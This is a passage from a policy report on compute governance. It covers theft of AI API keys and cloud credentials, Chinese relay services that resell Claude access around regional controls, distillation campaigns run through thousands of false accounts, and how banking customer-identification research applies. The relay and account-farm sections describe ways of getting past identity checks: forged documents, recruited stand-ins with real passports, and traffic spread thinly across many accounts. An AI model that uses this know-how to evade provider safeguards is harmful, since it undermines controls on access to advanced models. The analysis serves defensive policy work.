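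Railway's figure for affected workspaces is also a maximum. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Incident Report*, Railway's own account, that the intruder obtained customers' stored values from "at most" 1.85% of workspaces. An earlier EconoTimes article, *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026), noted that investigators could not tell which values the intruder had recovered.

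The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. AI writes the summaries, which the OECD does not present as its official view. One entry, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), describes malicious code that somebody slipped into LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting software to AI models. The attack affected over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software processes. These figures show how many keys might have leaked, but thieves may have used only a fraction of them.

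Real losses have been roughly the size Brucato imagined in 2024, some smaller and some larger. METR lost about $29,000 a day over three weeks and the Mexican company about $41,000 a day, while some of the Google victims lost more than twice Brucato's figure in a day. The cases suggest that a victim's usual spending affects how soon it notices the theft. A company that usually pays $180 a month would almost certainly notice a bill for $82,000, but METR's much larger loss looked like a busy month of research.

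### Answers, machines and chips

A stolen API key normally gets the thief only a model's answers, which may be text, code or images. The AI company still controls the chips, so the thief cannot run their own programs on them. Some AI companies let customers adjust an existing model through the same kind of key, but this is a much smaller job than training a new one. Thieves can still do harm with this access. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Sugue that securing these accounts would help protect everyone from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

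The models a stolen key gives access to may matter more than the size of the bill. METR sorts its data and credentials into four levels of sensitivity. The stolen key was at the second-lowest level because it worked only with models that anyone could pay to use. Keys for unreleased models, or for models without the usual safeguards, are one level higher. If a thief had one of those keys, a few hundred dollars' worth of use could worry a government more than $600,000 worth of role-play. In May 2026, METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to reach the most advanced models. It found no sign that they had obtained non-public data.

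A cloud credential with wider permissions lets a thief rent ordinary machines and run any program on them. Thieves have mostly used such credentials to mine cryptocurrency (earn digital coins by performing calculations), which is called cryptojacking. When Google examined 50 recently compromised machines in its cloud in 2021, it found mining on 86% of them. Google was using its own data, but the sample was very small. In 2023, Microsoft reported that cryptojacking through hijacked accounts had cost some of its customers more than $300,000.

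Thieves have also broken into much larger computers. In May 2020, supercomputing centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland took machines offline after intruders got in with researchers' stolen logins. The security team of EGI, a network of European research computing centres, reported that one group was using stolen credentials to move from centre to centre and mine cryptocurrency on the processors. The centres knew who their researchers were, and often which university employed them, but somebody else could still log in as them. However, the intruders were using ordinary processors, not large clusters of AI chips.

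There is much less evidence about stolen access to AI chips. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google as listing "GPU hardware provisioning" among the ways thieves make money from hijacked access. So some thieves are evidently starting up GPUs, the type of chip that most AI developers use, on victims' accounts. Muncaster does not say how many chips the thieves used or what they ran on them.

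Google also expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, because it pays so well. If Google is right, thieves will have less reason to take over the chips themselves. A reseller can send a subscriber's request through a stolen key and collect the money at once, whereas someone who takes over chips has to find a use for them and keep a job running until it finishes.

The Railway case comes closest to training. EconoTimes reported that Railway, in its first investigation, had mentioned model distillation when discussing the intruder's probable aims. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually so that a cheaper model can imitate a better one. A thief who did this would collect the answers through stolen keys but train the new model elsewhere, on another account or on chips the developer owned. The stolen accounts would show a great many questions and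 answers, but not the training run.

Training a large model from scratch on a hijacked account would be a different crime from any of these. The thief would need permission to start thousands of linked chips, and would have to keep them for weeks without anyone asking why. The thief in the METR case kept access for weeks without being questioned, but the stolen key could not start any chips.

### Making a stolen credential less useful

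Many of these thefts began with a credential that worked until somebody cancelled it. In the case Fortinet investigated, an intruder found an AWS administrator's key of this kind, used it to create a new user, signed that user up for AI models and began running them. Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, so a copy in an old file soon becomes useless. Fortinet recommends them "wherever workloads allow it".

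Short-lived credentials are less help against a quick thief, because a relay service that can start using one within minutes may have plenty of time before it expires. An intruder may also create new credentials, so the account holder has to restrict who can create them as well. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) explains that some intruders in Google's cases did this. METR has shortened the life of its credentials since the theft, but has not published any measure of the effect. Permanent keys probably survive mainly because they are convenient. A developer can paste one into a program and forget about it, while short-lived credentials require a system that keeps issuing new ones.

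Another approach is to bind a credential to a device, so that a copy will not work elsewhere. The device holds a secret that it never sends, and proves with each request that it has the secret. In one of Google's cases, a group used a fake website to persuade users of a genuine AI service to paste in their session tokens, the temporary credentials that keep a user logged in. The thieves could then use the service without a password or a second login step. If the service had bound the tokens to the users' machines, the copies would not have worked on the thieves' machines.

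The evidence for device binding is mostly this kind of reasoning about how thefts work. METR's case suggests a limit, because the intruder had gained lasting access to the server as well as the key and could have sent requests from the server itself. Binding is also awkward for cloud software, which often moves between machines, and it works only if the service receiving the credential checks the binding.

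Phishing-resistant login protects the earlier step of logging in. A security key or passkey will complete a login only on the genuine website, so a thief can't get in with just a password typed into a fake page. Google recommends phishing-resistant login for cloud accounts and developers' tools. But it would not have stopped the group with the fake website, because the victims logged in to the real service before they handed over their tokens. It also doesn't protect an API key, which a program uses without logging in as a person. According to The Hacker News, the most common way in was an exposed or stolen credential of a kind that often needs no new login. Phishing-resistant login would help the hospital if a thief tricked an employee, but not if a programmer had left a key in public code. It also costs money to equip staff, replace old systems and help people who lose their devices.

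### Limiting what a thief can take

A quota limits how much an account can use at once. Brucato's $46,080, for example, is the cost of using the full quota in four regions. A quota on chips would limit a thief's use of hardware in the same way. If a hospital's account may start only eight AI chips, a thief with the hospital's password cannot start 8,000. Of all these measures, quotas affect large training runs most directly, and the provider can apply them without knowing who is using the account.

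How well a quota limits a thief depends on how the provider handles requests to raise it. Large cloud providers commonly give new customers few or no advanced AI chips until they request them, but a thief with an administrator's credentials can make the request too. Customers of the big clouds also had to request access to AI models, and Brucato found that approval was automatic for some models and needed only a short form for others. A few months later, Sysdig saw thieves trying to switch the models on themselves. A provider could telephone a known contact at the customer before approving a thousand chips, but it also wants to make the sale, and customers want their chips quickly. Quotas offer the least protection for an AI company's account, which may already have permission to use thousands of chips.

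A hard spending cap limits the total cost by stopping the service when the account reaches a set amount, whereas a budget alert only sends a message. A cap of $1,000 would have saved the Mexican company about $81,000. METR could not have set a cap, because its AI supplier didn't offer one for that kind of key. METR has since added alerts where it can.

Customers have good reason to hesitate over hard caps. If the hospital's appointment system runs on an AI model, a cap could shut it down in the middle of a busy week. The provider also has to add up charges quickly, because a cap based on yesterday's total will not stop a thief who spends $100,000 today. A provider that makes customers pay for stolen use may have little reason to hurry, but that cannot fully explain the lack of caps, since METR's supplier was giving the credits away and still had no cap to offer. Caps are also less useful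 to a regulator because a thief with a hundred accounts can spend up to the limit on each.

Anomaly alerts flag use that does not fit the customer's habits. Each request from a thief may look normal, because it comes with a valid credential and does only what the credential allows, so the pattern of requests is more revealing. Business Standard (2026) lists sudden increases in use, unfamiliar regions, unusual models and activity outside business hours among the signs.

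Such alerts have a mixed record. Railway spotted its intruder within hours, but the thief still obtained keys that later led to a large bill. In one of Google's cases, thieves tested stolen keys with tiny requests and, according to David, the victim's detection tools missed them. METR overlooked three weeks of theft even though it was monitoring its systems. It responded partly by removing uninformative alerts, since people stop reading daily warnings. Fortinet advises against acting on first-time use of an AI service unless there is a second sign, such as a new user or an unfamiliar internet address.

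Poor records and divided responsibilities also delay alerts. AWS's detailed log of requests to AI models is off by default, and Sysdig saw thieves disable it where customers had turned it on. Business Standard reports that many companies leave AI bills to finance or IT departments, so the person who sees a strange charge may not be the one looking for intruders.

An alert that comes a day late does little for a customer who has already lost $100,000, but it would be early enough to interrupt a training run that needs 60 days. However, most accounts with enough chips for such a run belong to AI companies, where heavy use is normal, as it is at METR, so a thief's use may be harder to notice.

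## How well do sign-up checks hold against false and resold accounts?

Someone who opens an account under a false identity, unlike a thief with a stolen key, has to get past the provider's sign-up checks. The best evidence on how well those checks work comes from the resale of access to AI models. The leading American AI companies refuse customers in China, but many people there want to use their models, and a large market has grown up to supply them.

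This market sells a model's answers rather than time on chips, so it is only a partial guide to the checks a cloud provider might run. Evasion is easier here than it would be for a large training run, because each question stands alone and a buyer can spread a million of them over thousands of small accounts. The chips in a training run have to work together, and a customer who wants thousands of linked chips will probably have to talk to a salesperson. Detection is also easier here, since an AI company, unlike a cloud provider, handles the text of every request. The identity checks are much the same in both businesses, so a merchant who can supply a phone number, a payment card or a stranger willing to show a passport can do so for a cloud account as well.

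### The relay trade

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the strictest regional controls, according to Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who investigated the trade in May for the newsletter ChinaTalk. A new customer needs a phone number, a payment card and a matching billing address from outside China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another unsupported region, wherever the company operates. This closed a gap for Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad, but it works only if Anthropic can find out who owns its customers.

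Chinese developers get round these rules through relay services, which run their servers outside China. The developer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

Qian found that the relays rely on a chain of specialists who mostly never meet. Account merchants open or buy accounts in bulk, and other suppliers sell the foreign phone numbers and payment cards required at sign-up. The relay manages a pool of these accounts and replaces the ones Anthropic bans. Its buyers include students, professors, programmers and companies, as well as smaller resellers who sell access through the shopping site Taobao. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic shuts down one relay, the merchants can still supply accounts and there is still demand for them.

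The suppliers have also adapted to identity checks. Some use AI to produce false documents or faces. Others send agents to poorer countries in Africa or Latin America to recruit real people to complete the check in person. Qian cites an earlier black market where iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, meant for the identity project Worldcoin, sold for less than $30 each. Better forgery detection will not stop a recruited stand-in, who has a genuine passport and a matching face but no connection with the person who will use the account.

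Qian found that relays usually charged about one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and put the discount at 70–90%. In Vectoral's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, Matt Lenhard reports an even cheaper offer of $3,333 in official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. (The article converts this to $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, probably a slip for 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit.) The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks received a combined 3.6 million visits a month, though one developer may account for many visits.

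Both investigations give better evidence of what relays advertise than of what they own. Qian relied on desk research and informal conversations. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Lenhard's main source was a thread on a Chinese-language forum. Neither Qian nor Lenhard could say how many accounts the relays hold or how they obtained them.

The accounts that merchants resell come from different sources. Some merchants collect the free credit given to new accounts, misuse university discounts, or divide one $200 subscription among several people. Others use stolen cards or, as in Palo Alto Networks' cases, stolen keys. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* put stolen credentials first among the reasons for the low prices, but Qian herself called the share of accounts bought with stolen cards difficult to verify. An identity check might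 expose a false name, but it would not expose a real subscriber who lets five strangers use the account.

Relays also make money by cheating their buyers. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited 17 relays and found that many substituted other models for the ones they advertised. According to Qian's summary, a model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test on which the real model scored almost 84%. A relay can also keep every question and answer and sell the logs as training data. Several Chinese developers said the profit came from these sales, but Qian could not confirm how often they happen.

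### What the provider can see

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai uses a relay with a server in Singapore, and the relay uses an account that a stranger in Kenya opened with a real passport. Anthropic's records will show the Kenyan's name, the address of the Singapore server and perhaps a payment card from a third country. The relay's operator may be able to identify the programmer from a WeChat payment, but may not if the programmer bought access from a small reseller on Taobao. Anthropic receives every question the programmer asks, but has no account information that identifies the programmer.

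Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case that shows why a government might care about false and resold accounts. Somebody had opened an account with a randomly generated email address, and the sign-up details would have led an investigator only to that address. Within days, more than a dozen unrelated customers had used the account to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The research could help someone weaken such a virus or make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the logins to internet addresses that a banned account farm had also used, and it learned about the laboratory from the application itself.

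An account with many people behind it can be legitimate. OpenRouter, for example, passes on its customers' requests under open agreements with the AI companies and at normal prices. AI companies would lose legitimate business if they banned every intermediary, so they have to work out which ones are hiding their customers and why.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Anthropic says that some of the heaviest users of false accounts are rival AI developers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of secretly using Claude's answers for distillation. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One relay network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at the same time and made the developers' questions harder to pick out by mixing them with those of unrelated customers.

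In a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the US Senate's banking committee, Anthropic made a further accusation, calling a campaign by people linked to Alibaba the largest it knew of (ChinaTechNews, *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic*, 2026). By September it had raised its figures for Alibaba and accused seven Chinese companies in all. The figures in the table are Anthropic's own. Some of the periods overlap, so adding the rows would count some exchanges twice.

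| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before 23 February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba, as reported in June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| Alibaba, as reported in September | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
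| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

Some of these accounts were far busier than others. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days, an average of about 1,100 a day for each of its 273 accounts. In one episode, Anthropic says, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If the network spread those requests evenly over its 5,380 accounts, each sent about six a day, fewer than many ordinary users send. A limit on each account's use would stop Zhipu quickly but might never affect Moonshot.

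The Moonshot episode also complicates the idea of a final user, because Moonshot sent Claude requests that other people had written. Those people thought they were using Kimi, and Anthropic's customer records did not list them. One of them, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person for analysis.

Anthropic says it identified the companies by comparing internet addresses, servers and technical details of the requests, sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. In DeepSeek's case, groups of accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Customer records alone would have shown thousands of separate people. A cloud provider could also look for shared cards and coordinated timing without opening a customer's files.

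MiniMax also appears to have used a front. According to Anthropic, it set up a relay through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The relay sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect customers' exchanges as training data. That motive is plausible, but a relay run only to make money in China might well sell the same models, since customers there cannot get them directly.

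Outsiders have only part of the evidence, because Anthropic has published totals and descriptions of methods but not the account records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that restrict them. Still, Uren (2026) notes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Google and OpenAI made similar complaints in February, and relays of the kind Anthropic describes advertise in public. The general pattern seems well established. Each company's exact share is harder to confirm, particularly when one relay serves several companies. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts it had linked to Alibaba.

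None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. The Chinese government responded later, after American officials accused Moonshot of copying US models to build Kimi K3, released in July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) says the accusations lack evidence and a legal basis, and calls them a double standard on the grounds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The statement does not address the false accounts, which a developer would not need in order to distil a model that its maker allows anyone to use.

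### What the AI companies changed

In February Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because these were the routes people most often exploited to open false accounts. In April it began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. By September its systems could trigger this check when they detected signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and anyone who failed it lost the account.

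In 2025, OpenAI introduced a check on organisations that want to use some of its most advanced models through an API. Someone must verify the organisation with a government ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit is useful against account merchants because it makes each person they recruit less valuable. The check does not establish whether the person who verifies an organisation has anything to do with its work.

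Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can ban the whole group, not just the accounts it notices. It also shares technical signs of abuse with other AI companies and cloud providers. These measures go beyond checking customers at sign-up, and Anthropic could do much of this without knowing anybody's real name.

### Whether it worked

The evidence on the effect of the identity checks is indirect and mostly discouraging. Qian found large discounts in May, after the checks had begun, and Lenhard later found a larger one. If the checks had made usable accounts scarce, prices would probably have risen. But the two offers were for different packages, and a relay that sells its customers' logs or substitutes cheaper models can keep its prices low even when accounts cost more.

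Bans have had little lasting effect on the best-resourced users. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Qian thinks suppliers can replace a banned account within hours. Alibaba's reported total also grew from 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter to over 151 million in the September report, which suggests that bans did not hold it back for long. But better detection and a longer period may explain part of the increase, and nobody knows how large the total would have been without the checks.

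The checks also miss people because Anthropic applies them selectively. Qian mentions in her acknowledgements that she could still use Claude from mainland China without showing her ID, by using a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies preferred Claude for writing code, so demand has continued despite the restrictions. Lenhard guesses that stricter identity checks will push abuse towards companies that build products on the models. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot may answer a stranger's programming questions at the shop's expense, without the stranger needing an account with the AI company.

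The strongest evidence for checking customers comes from models that very few people can use. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Anthropic can report only the attempts it notices, and someone using an approved customer's stolen account would get round the restriction. Still, buying 5,000 accounts does not help a developer if none of them has access to the model it wants. A cloud provider could restrict its largest clusters in the same way and would have relatively few customers to investigate.

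Uren expects government action against the relay market to have limited effect because so many people profit from it. He finds penalties for the companies behind distillation more promising, and Anthropic pointed out in its letter that Alibaba has a New York stock listing and operations in the United States. But according to Uren, the US government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its Entity List in June, and held back to avoid increasing tensions with Beijing.

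### Who bears the cost

A customer who triggers an identity check must submit a passport image and a picture of their face to keep using a service they may already have paid for. Some will be honest customers, such as travellers or people who use a virtual private network for privacy, who may look rather like a relay's customers. In its account of the checks, Anthropic does not report how many people it asks for identification or how many it wrongly shuts out, so it is difficult to judge whether it has set the trigger sensibly.

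The people whom agents recruit in poorer countries may be harmed more. Qian warns that whoever buys their faces and documents for one AI account can reuse them to open bank accounts or make convincing fake videos, and the person whose identity was used may have to deal with the police or the debt. Relay customers also take a risk, because the operator can read everything they send. Many are students and programmers doing ordinary work who would otherwise have a weaker model or none.

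A cloud provider that introduced light identity checks for every customer would face the same suppliers. Anthropic found that relay networks already spread their traffic over third-party cloud platforms as well as its own service. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* surveys websites that claim to sell ready-made accounts for many kinds of online service, and lists small rented servers among the services at risk. One site sells email and social media accounts from $2.10. A recruited stranger with a genuine passport could probably satisfy the 2024 identification proposal's "reasonable belief" test for one small server, but would have more trouble explaining an order for 10,000 chips.

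## How well has customer identification worked in banking?

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on a system that banks have used for more than thirty years. Researchers have tested parts of that system directly, and governments have published figures on what it costs and produces. The results are poor enough to be a concern for compute governance, although some of the reasons for the poor results do not apply to a company that rents out chips by the thousand.

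### What a bank has to do

Nearly every country follows the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. Under these standards, a bank first identifies a new customer by asking for details such as a name and address. It then verifies them, usually against a passport or another official document. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners.

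The bank's duties continue after the account opens. It learns what is normal for the customer's business and looks for payments that do not fit. If something seems wrong, it sends a suspicious-activity report to a government office (FinCEN in the United States). Investigators can search these reports later. American banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, even when nothing about them seems suspicious.

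FATF expects banks to take a "risk-based approach", which means checking risky customers more thoroughly than safe ones. American regulators still favour this approach. A rule FinCEN proposed in 2026 would have banks focus more on higher-risk customers, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN issues proposed rule revising the AML program requirements for financial institutions*.

### Ordering an anonymous company by email

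A shell company has no real business of its own, but it can hold a bank account or rent a server. Most shell companies are legal and harmless. But if nobody has recorded who controls one, investigators who trace a crime to the company cannot trace it any further. In practice, that record depends on formation agents, which are law firms and specialist businesses that set up companies for other people.

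Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether these agents ask for identification. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted a company to reduce tax, limit liability and maintain confidentiality, and most asked which identity documents the agent would need. The researchers classed an agent as compliant if it wanted a certified copy of a passport or similar photo ID, partly compliant if it accepted weaker proof, and non-compliant if it offered a company without any identification.

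Of the agents who replied, 22% asked for no identification and another 26% accepted weaker proof of identity. The researchers also calculated the average number of agents a customer would have to approach to get one offer of an untraceable company. A higher number is better because it means these companies are harder to get.

| Agents | Approaches needed per untraceable offer |
|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 |
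| Developing countries | 12 |
| Rich countries | 7.8 |
| United States (separate sample) | 10.9 |

Tax havens did best, which few people expected. In Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, no agent offered to set up a company without identification. The American figure looks better than the one for rich countries only because 77% of the emails in the US sample went unanswered. Among the American agents who replied, 41.5% asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Specialist incorporation services were much more likely than law firms to reply, and especially unlikely to ask who the customer was. Only 10 of the 1,722 agents in the US sample asked for certified identification.

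Most of the agents who did not reply had probably not been screening anybody. To check whether their silence was a polite way of turning down a suspicious customer, the researchers sent them a bland message asking whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too.

The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email. In one, the consultant came from a low-corruption country such as Norway. In another, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and advised on government contracts. Internationally, 8.7% of the first group and 8.9% of the second received an offer that required no identification. Agents were more careful when the consultant worked for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia and came from a country chosen to suggest terrorist financing, but 5.4% of those emails still received such an offer.

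Reminding agents of the international rules made little difference. Mentioning that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, enforces disclosure did reduce the share of American agents offering anonymous companies, from 11.1% to 7.6%. But the share asking for documents barely rose, and more agents failed to reply. The threat of enforcement seems to have led some agents to avoid the customer rather than check his identity.

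The researchers did not go on to buy the companies, so some agents who asked for no identification by email might still have asked for a passport before filing the papers.

### Ten years later

The team repeated the test in 2020–21 with about 5,400 approaches, and Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the two rounds. (The published percentages do not add up to exactly 100.)

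| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Weaker identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

Governments had tightened the rules on company ownership between the two rounds, but agents had not become more careful. The apparent decline in care may not be real, because the second round used a different and larger pool of agents, though the lack of improvement is harder to explain that way.

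This may be partly because governments put their effort into public registers of owners, which accepted entries without proof. The British register, for example, once listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

Findley and colleagues compared countries' laws in 2010 with how their agents behaved. Agents complied more in countries with stricter laws, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. The United States was the most important exception, because its agents complied far less than would be expected from its laws.

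The original team also tested banks, which might be expected to do better than formation agents because regulators inspect them and can fine them billions of dollars. The team set up twelve real companies and used them to approach about 12,000 banks and other financial firms for corporate accounts (*Behavioral Institutionalism*, 2021). Some of the companies looked harmless, while others suggested corruption, tax evasion or terrorist financing. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks barely distinguished between them, if at all, in their willingness to offer an account or in how well they identified the owners. The amount of money on offer made little difference either. The researchers think the banks were probably following routines, which would explain both results.

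### What the system costs and catches

Estimates of the share of criminal money that authorities intercept are all very low. interest.co.nz cites a United Nations figure of 0.2% worldwide from 2011 and a Europol figure of 1.1% for Europe from 2016. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates less than 0.1%. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol compares the roughly $3 billion recovered each year with $3 trillion in criminal income and more than $300 billion in compliance costs.

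These figures are uncertain because nobody can count criminal income directly, and Pol calls the data "poorly validated" in the paper's abstract. Comparing costs with seizures also leaves out any crimes the checks deter and any convictions they help to secure. Judge and Kashyap (2024) accept in *Anti-Money Laundering* that the system's effect is hard to measure, but still conclude that it is expensive and "seems far from effective". GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the government does not consistently track the outcomes of its efforts against illicit finance.

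El Khoury (2026) writes in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* that money laundering has not meaningfully declined after decades of effort. Illicit finance still seems to be around 2–5% of the world economy, the range quoted for years. That is discouraging, but it does not show how much there would be without the rules.

Bank reports seem more useful for investigating a known suspect than for finding one. ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026) says that IRS criminal investigators searched the reports in 94% of their cases the previous year, and that nearly 80% of investigations had a main subject linked to a suspicious-activity report. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, stresses that such reports started only 11.7% of IRS investigations. Investigators seem to get most of their leads elsewhere and then use the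 banks' records to follow them up.

Cato counts more than 28.7 million reports in the 2025 fiscal year, most of them about large cash transactions. From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of the cash reports in FinCEN's search system, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The government set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it. If it had kept pace with inflation, it would have been $72,880 by 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports each year since 2014.

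A fixed compute threshold could become outdated in the same way. As chips become cheaper, ordinary companies will use amounts of compute that only the leading developers could once afford, and a regulator could end up with many reports that nobody reads.

Customer identification also harms some honest customers. A bank that is unsure about someone may find it cheaper to close the account than to investigate. Many countries forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so a person who loses an account by mistake may never learn why or be able to correct the error. This secrecy also makes it hard to know how many closures are mistaken. A small AI company that lost its cloud account in this way could lose its product too.

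### Real people and forged ones

A money mule is someone who lets a criminal use their bank account, usually for a fee. Some mules know they are helping a criminal, while others think they have a job processing payments. Police operations coordinated by Europol have identified thousands of them in a single year. A mule can pass every identity check with genuine documents, as can the strangers whom account merchants recruit to pass AI companies' checks. The bank's best chance of noticing comes later, for instance when $20,000 arrives in a student's account and is sent abroad the same afternoon.

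AI has made it easier for criminals to open accounts without a mule. FinCEN warned in November 2024 that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, including identity documents altered or created with AI. Some criminals had opened accounts this way and used them to move the proceeds of fraud. The warning shows that the method can work, but not how often, because banks can only report the fakes they suspect. A modern passport contains a chip with the issuing government's digital signature, so reading the chip would expose a forged picture.

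### Who owns an American company?

Egan and Heim hoped that ownership filings under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 would help against shell companies. The Act covered about 32 million companies. FinCEN narrowed the filing rule to about 20,000 companies in March 2025, and the change became permanent on 14 August 2026, as Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state or tribal jurisdiction still have to file.

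These companies must name their foreign owners but not their American ones, so PPC Land goes too far in saying that the remaining filings contain no information about any person. A company formed in Delaware files nothing, even if all its owners live abroad. A foreign company that rents American chips over the internet without registering in a state does not have to file either.

The Treasury argues in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the change spares millions of law-abiding businesses a burden "without compromising our national security". In October, 21 attorneys general sued to overturn the rule and to stop FinCEN from deleting the records it already holds. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), those records might include evidence of unsolved crimes.

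Unlike cloud providers, banks must ask corporate customers who owns them, though less often than before. ICBA's *FinCEN relaxes certain beneficial owner requirements* (2026) explains that since February a bank must ask when a company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on earlier answers, or when its own risk procedures require it.

### How far the comparison holds

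The shell-company experiment tested agents who sell a cheap product. An agent who earns a few hundred dollars from a sale has little reason to spend a day investigating the buyer. A cloud provider negotiating a contract for thousands of chips can afford to meet the directors, visit the offices and ask where the money comes from. It would also have far fewer customers to check this way than a bank has.

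The provider also meters usage, so it has better information about quantity than a bank, which sees only the payments that pass through its own accounts. A launderer can move money through several countries in a day, but a large training run stays in known buildings for weeks.

A large contract also gives the provider a reason not to ask questions about the customer. Findley and colleagues point out that some of the biggest banks in Scandinavia took part in huge money-laundering schemes for years, despite strict regulation. A provider may similarly find it hard to turn away a customer who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips.

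The other difficulty is that a cloud provider can't easily tell what a customer is using its chips for. Every bank transfer has a sender and a recipient, so a bank can question a payment from a bakery to an arms dealer. Computing has no recipient to check. A provider that doesn't look at its customer's code sees only that the chips are busy, and a forbidden training run may look much like a permitted one. Cloud providers also lack the decades of known cases that banks can learn from and the common place where banks report suspicions.

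### What is worth borrowing

The record supports thorough identity and ownership checks for the largest customers, if someone inspects the companies doing the checking. Findley and colleagues found near-perfect results in several countries that regulate formation agents, and very poor results in the United States, which largely did not regulate them. A regulator could test cloud providers the same way, by posing as a suspicious customer who wants a thousand chips and seeing what they ask.

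Letting each provider decide how thoroughly to check customers would be risky, since banks with that freedom treated dangerous and harmless customers almost alike. A rule requiring an interview, proof of funds and a named owner for customers above a certain number of chips would be cruder but easier to enforce.

Monitoring customers after sign-up deserves a larger share of effort than banks give it. Identity checks are among banks' largest compliance costs, averaging 29% of compliance spending at 11 American institutions that GAO studied, according to Reg Report's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). But of a bank's duties, only monitoring has much chance of exposing a mule or a thief. Providers should also keep records that investigators can search, because bank reports seem to help most with cases that have already begun.

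The record offers much less support for light identity checks on every small customer, which a hired mule can pass.

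## How does re-renting data-centre capacity hide the final user?

A provider may meet a customer's directors, visit its offices and trace its money, and still not know who uses the chips, because the customer may have rented them to re-rent to someone else. Most of the evidence about re-renting comes from investigations into how Chinese companies get Nvidia's best chips. The United States restricts the sale of these chips to China, so officials and journalists have had reason to track them.

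### From the chip maker to the tenant

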